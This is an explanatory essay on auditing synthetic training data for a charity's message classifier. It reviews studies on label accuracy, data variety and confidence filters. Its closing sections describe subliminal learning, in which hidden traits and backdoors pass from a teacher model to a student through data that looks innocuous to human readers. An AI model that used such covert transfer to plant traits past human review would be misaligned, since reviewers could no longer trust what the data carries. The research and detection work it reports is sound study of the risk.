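Even if the charity's raters and filter leave only messages that are civil, free of stereotypes and correctly labelled, those messages might still train a poor sorter. If every thank-you note opens with "Thank you so much for", raters judging one note at a time will approve them all, but the sorter may not recognise a tenant's thank-you note that opens differently.

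Checking single items doesn't measure how varied the whole dataset is, which situations it covers or how many messages carry each label. Finding out how useful the data are for training requires training models on different selections and testing them on real text. Results from several studies that did this cast some doubt on the audit's fourth premise, that what a rater can see in one item determines whether the data are fit for use.

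### Variety can matter more than clean labels

Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, had GPT-3 write training data for eight classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They trained a small language model, BERT, on about 5,600 texts per task. To vary the texts, they tried making GPT-3 choose unlikely words more often and making the words it had already used most less likely. Both methods made the labels less accurate but produced better classifiers than using neither method. A team that compared these batches only by checking the label on each text would therefore have chosen a worse training set.

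Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, compared training data for detecting cyberbullying. A classifier trained on authentic data reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for one trained on authentic text labeled by a language model and 75.8% for one trained on fully synthetic data. Roughly speaking, replacing the human labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and replacing the text lowered it by another 3.3. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the synthetic messages may be less diverse or more clear-cut than real ones. Raters checking messages individually would be unlikely to reject them for this, since a clear-cut message is easy to approve.

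### Correct the label or delete the text?

Chung and colleagues also tested correcting wrong labels and removing texts that fell outside the task or fitted none of its labels. In the most varied batches, correcting every wrong label raised the trained model's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. It also increased the combined gain from the two methods for increasing variety, from 9.4 points to 17.8. Removing out-of-scope texts did not consistently improve accuracy.

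The comparison favours correcting labels over removing out-of-scope texts. A model, rather than a person, corrected the labels. In most tasks it was a classifier trained on the task's real, human-labelled data, so some of the gain may come from what the classifier had learned from that data. For the removal, one author marked 360 texts per task and a simple classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Four tasks had too few out-of-scope texts to continue with, and in three of the other four such texts made up less than 4% of the sample, so removing them could hardly have helped much.

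The study also didn't compare relabelling mislabelled texts with deleting them, so it doesn't show which the charity should do. Relabelling seems better if the message is otherwise usable. Relabelling "Thanks for nothing" as a complaint, for example, keeps an example of sarcasm in the training data and can teach the sorter that complaints sometimes contain "thanks". The charity may then have to generate more thank-you notes to replace those it relabelled.

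Relabeling every text by hand may not be necessary. In the most varied batches, Chung and colleagues needed only 180 checked texts to train small classifiers that corrected the labels on the rest. Models trained on the corrected data classified the test texts more accurately than GPT-3 did when given a few examples.

### Training on the best and worst labels

Aperstein and Apartsin tested deletion more directly. They trained BERT on different parts of their 10,000 synthetic course reviews, chosen by the LLM judge's scores, which human raters had broadly confirmed. They then tested it on 2,829 real student comments. The error below is the average squared difference between predicted and true sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, over eight training runs:

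| Training reviews | Number | Average judge's score | Sentiment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring quarter | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.389 |
| Highest-scoring half | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.356 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.411 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.351 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.710 |

The best half beat a random half in seven of the eight runs, and a smaller model showed a similar gain. So the reviews the judge scores higher are better training data. But the best half did no better than the full collection, and the best quarter did worse. A team that already has all 10,000 reviews would halve its training cost by keeping only the best half, but it would not get a better model.

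Training on the lowest quarter produced a far worse model, and this also held for the smaller model and on a second collection of real feedback. But training on the full collection, which includes those 2,500 reviews, worked as well as training on any selection. Bad labels apparently do much less harm when better ones outnumber them. Aperstein and Apartsin call the lowest quarter an "active liability", which is true of training on it alone. They did not train a model on the other three quarters, which would be closer to what the charity's filter keeps.

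High-scoring reviews may also differ in other ways, such as length, so the researchers matched 3,441 pairs of reviews with the same requested aspects and similar sentiment, length and formality, but very different scores. The model trained on the high-scoring reviews had a lower error in all three runs, averaging 0.412 against 0.519 for the model trained on the low-scoring ones. The researchers attribute this difference to label faithfulness alone. That goes slightly too far, because a judge also finds a sentiment more easily when the wording is blunt, and blunt reviews may be easier to learn from.

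Filtering helped much less with the other part of the task, finding which aspects a comment mentions, where the best half and the random half gave practically equal results. Using real text instead of synthetic text made a far larger difference. BERT reached an F1 of 0.40 at finding aspects in the real comments when trained on all the synthetic reviews, and 0.77 when trained on about 2,000 real comments. Training on the synthetic reviews first and then on the real comments gave 0.78, an improvement too small to rely on.

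Wrong labels also distort test scores. Aperstein and Apartsin tested BERT on 1,000 synthetic reviews held back from training. Its F1 was 0.276 on the full set and 0.307 on the reviews whose labels the judge fully accepted. Those reviews may be easier, but a wrong label in a test set also makes a correct answer count as an error. If the charity tests its sorter on synthetic messages, people should check every test label, even if they check only a sample of the training labels.

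### When the cleanest selection didn't win

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* compared five ways of selecting synthetic examples of news topics and sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, every method chose 64 examples from the same pool. A classifier then trained on those and 64 real examples. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes:

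| Selection | Labels an LLM judge accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 77% | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 89% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 87% | 0.128 |
| Strict filter, then random choice | 84% | 0.133 |
| Strict filter, then ranking | 90% | 0.163 |
| Real examples only | – | 0.116 |

The selection whose labels the judge rated most accurate did slightly worse than taking the first 64 examples. Within the eight combinations, the rank correlation between judged label correctness and Macro-F1 was practically zero, averaging 0.04.

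This is weaker evidence against audits than it looks. All the scores are very low. A three-class sentiment classifier that gave every text the same answer would score about 0.17 if the classes were equally common. In three of the eight combinations, nearly every selection got the same score because the classifier had collapsed. Without those three, the correlation across the five methods rises to 0.50. The paper says that its finding becomes stronger on this subset, because the best method's lead over the one with the cleanest labels grows. But the higher correlation is evidence against the finding, though five methods are too few to establish a correlation.

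The winning selection was also clean, with the second-most accurate labels and the highest judged quality. Every result comes from a single training run, and the differences from the first 64 examples were within the margin of error. No speaker of the four languages checked the texts or the judge's verdicts. Still, the study gives teams reason to doubt that a small lead in an automatic audit predicts a better model.

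The paper's main explanation is that strict filters removed useful training examples. An example passed only if, after the generator rewrote it to fit a different label, a classifier trained on the 64 real examples predicted the new label. Training on those 64 examples alone gave a Macro-F1 of only 0.116, so that classifier probably filtered poorly and may have rejected examples because of its own errors. In Amharic, only a third of the rewritten examples passed, compared with more than half in each of the other languages. On Amharic news, the strict filter with ranking scored 0.105, against 0.286 for the first 64. The paper doesn't test this explanation experimentally. It rejects the idea that the winning method did better by preserving more variety, because that method's selection was the least varied of the five by the paper's own measure.

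### A filter that keeps only what it recognises

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) ran a much larger experiment with a similar filter in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*. Their generator, GPT-3 Curie, is long obsolete, but the filtering problem isn't specific to it. For each of six collections of toxic and harmless comments, they fine-tuned one copy of the generator on the toxic comments and another on the harmless ones, and had each copy write about 40,000 more. A classifier trained on the original comments then kept only the texts it assigned to the intended class with a confidence of at least 0.7.

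In the worst case, the filter kept 1,521 of 42,540 texts meant to be toxic and 41,790 of 43,479 meant to be harmless, turning an almost even batch into one with about 27 harmless texts for every toxic one. Adding this batch to the original comments lowered the best classifier's F1 from 93% to 84%. None of the four hate speech collections benefited from synthetic text. The best result was for patronising language, where F1 rose from about 72% to 74% when the synthetic texts were used only to balance the classes. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz haven't tested whether this small gain is statistically significant.

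The researchers suspect that GPT-3's built-in restrictions stopped it from writing much toxic text, in which case the filter was right to discard 96% of that class. But the classifier may also have missed toxic comments that were unlike those it had trained on. The paper reports no human check of the rejected texts, and reading a few hundred would have helped tell these explanations apart.

If the classifier was at fault, the filter removed the most useful examples. A classifier learns little from comments that an earlier version of itself already labels correctly and with confidence. It could learn more from toxic comments that the earlier version labeled harmless, but this filter removes all of them by design. An earlier team still reported clear gains from a similar filter on GPT-2 text, possibly because its starting classifiers were weaker and benefited from more examples of familiar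 kinds.

The charity can check for these problems by counting how many messages of each label enter and leave its filter. It could then train one sorter on all 10,000 messages, one on the 8,000 that the filter kept, and one on 8,000 chosen at random. It would need permission to test all three on a few hundred real messages. Without the sorter trained on the random set, the charity couldn't tell harm done by the filter from the effect of having less data.

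### Traits that reading can't reveal

Someone who read and counted enough of the texts could notice a missing kind of message or a lopsided class. But careful reading would not reveal subliminal learning, which Cloud and others reported in 2025. A language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait.

In a typical experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *Mechanist* (2026) explains that, before training, researchers discard examples that have formatting faults or whose meaning might be linked to the trait, so a rater who read every remaining line would see only numbers.

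*Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that in most of the research, teacher and student start from the same base model, so this work provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models. The charity has little reason to worry if its sorter is a small classifier unrelated to the generator. The risk is more serious if it fine-tunes a copy of the generator to sort messages or draft replies.

Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers disagree about how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another study also found the effect only with LoRA, but treats this dependence on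 LoRA as part of the mechanism, not as an artifact. The dispute makes little practical difference to a team that uses LoRA, because both sides accept that traits can transfer that way. The results on OpenAI's models can't settle the dispute because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Research on how the transfer happens helps explain why readers would miss it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly removes the effect. In a list of numbers, the choice might be between 782 and 786, and neither would look odd. The paper also cites evidence that a teacher's instructions act much like a fixed shift in its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar shift. *Subliminal Learning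 as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) builds on a related idea by measuring the student's drift towards the trait and using the result to control training.

The traits can be more complex than a favourite animal. For *Beyond Owls*, researchers trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small, randomly constructed neural network, which the student could not do. They then trained the student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to general instructions, and found that such an ability can transfer. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue, can transfer too. However, the animal experiments may show less than they seem to. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that they can't distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that has only learned to mention them more often.

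In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, seven traits usually faded or held steady as each model trained the next. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a reader might notice.

A model that only judges text may also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained on its own outputs, using scores from an LLM judge. The student never saw the judge's writing but still acquired the judge's hidden trait through the scores. When the researchers removed the differences between judges' scores, the trait no longer transferred. The experiment used scores as rewards, so it doesn't show that a filter which only keeps or rejects texts would have the same effect.

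Teams that fine-tune a related model may be able to find an acquired trait by inspecting the model, even when reading the data doesn't reveal it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies the trait from the changes LoRA made to the student, without access to the training data.
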